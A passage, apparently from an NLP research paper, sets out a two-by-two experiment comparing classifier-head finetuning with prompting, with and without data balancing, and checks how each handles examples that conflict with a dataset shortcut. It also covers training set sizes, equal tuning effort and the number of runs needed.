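| Classifier head | A | B |
| Prompt | C | D |

Let A be accuracy on examples that conflict with the shortcut after finetuning with a classifier head on unbalanced data. Let B be the accuracy with balancing alone, C with a prompt alone, and D with both. The effect of balancing alone is B − A, and the effect of the prompt alone is C − A. If (D − C) − (B − A) is positive, balancing helps more with a prompt than with a classifier head. Utama and colleagues (2021) measured A and C for RoBERTa-large, and Rajaee and colleagues measured C and D for BERT, but neither group measured B.

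Researchers would need to repeat the comparison at several training set sizes, from a few hundred examples to as many as balancing allows, because the prompt's advantage in ordinary accuracy shrinks as the training set grows. They would also need to put equal effort into tuning each version and report accuracy separately for the ordinary test set, for examples where the shortcut gives the right answer, and for examples where it gives the wrong one.

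Three runs of each version would not be enough. If scores had a standard deviation of 16.5 points, as in Rajaee and colleagues' balanced runs, reducing the standard error of the difference between two versions to five points would take about 22 runs of each.
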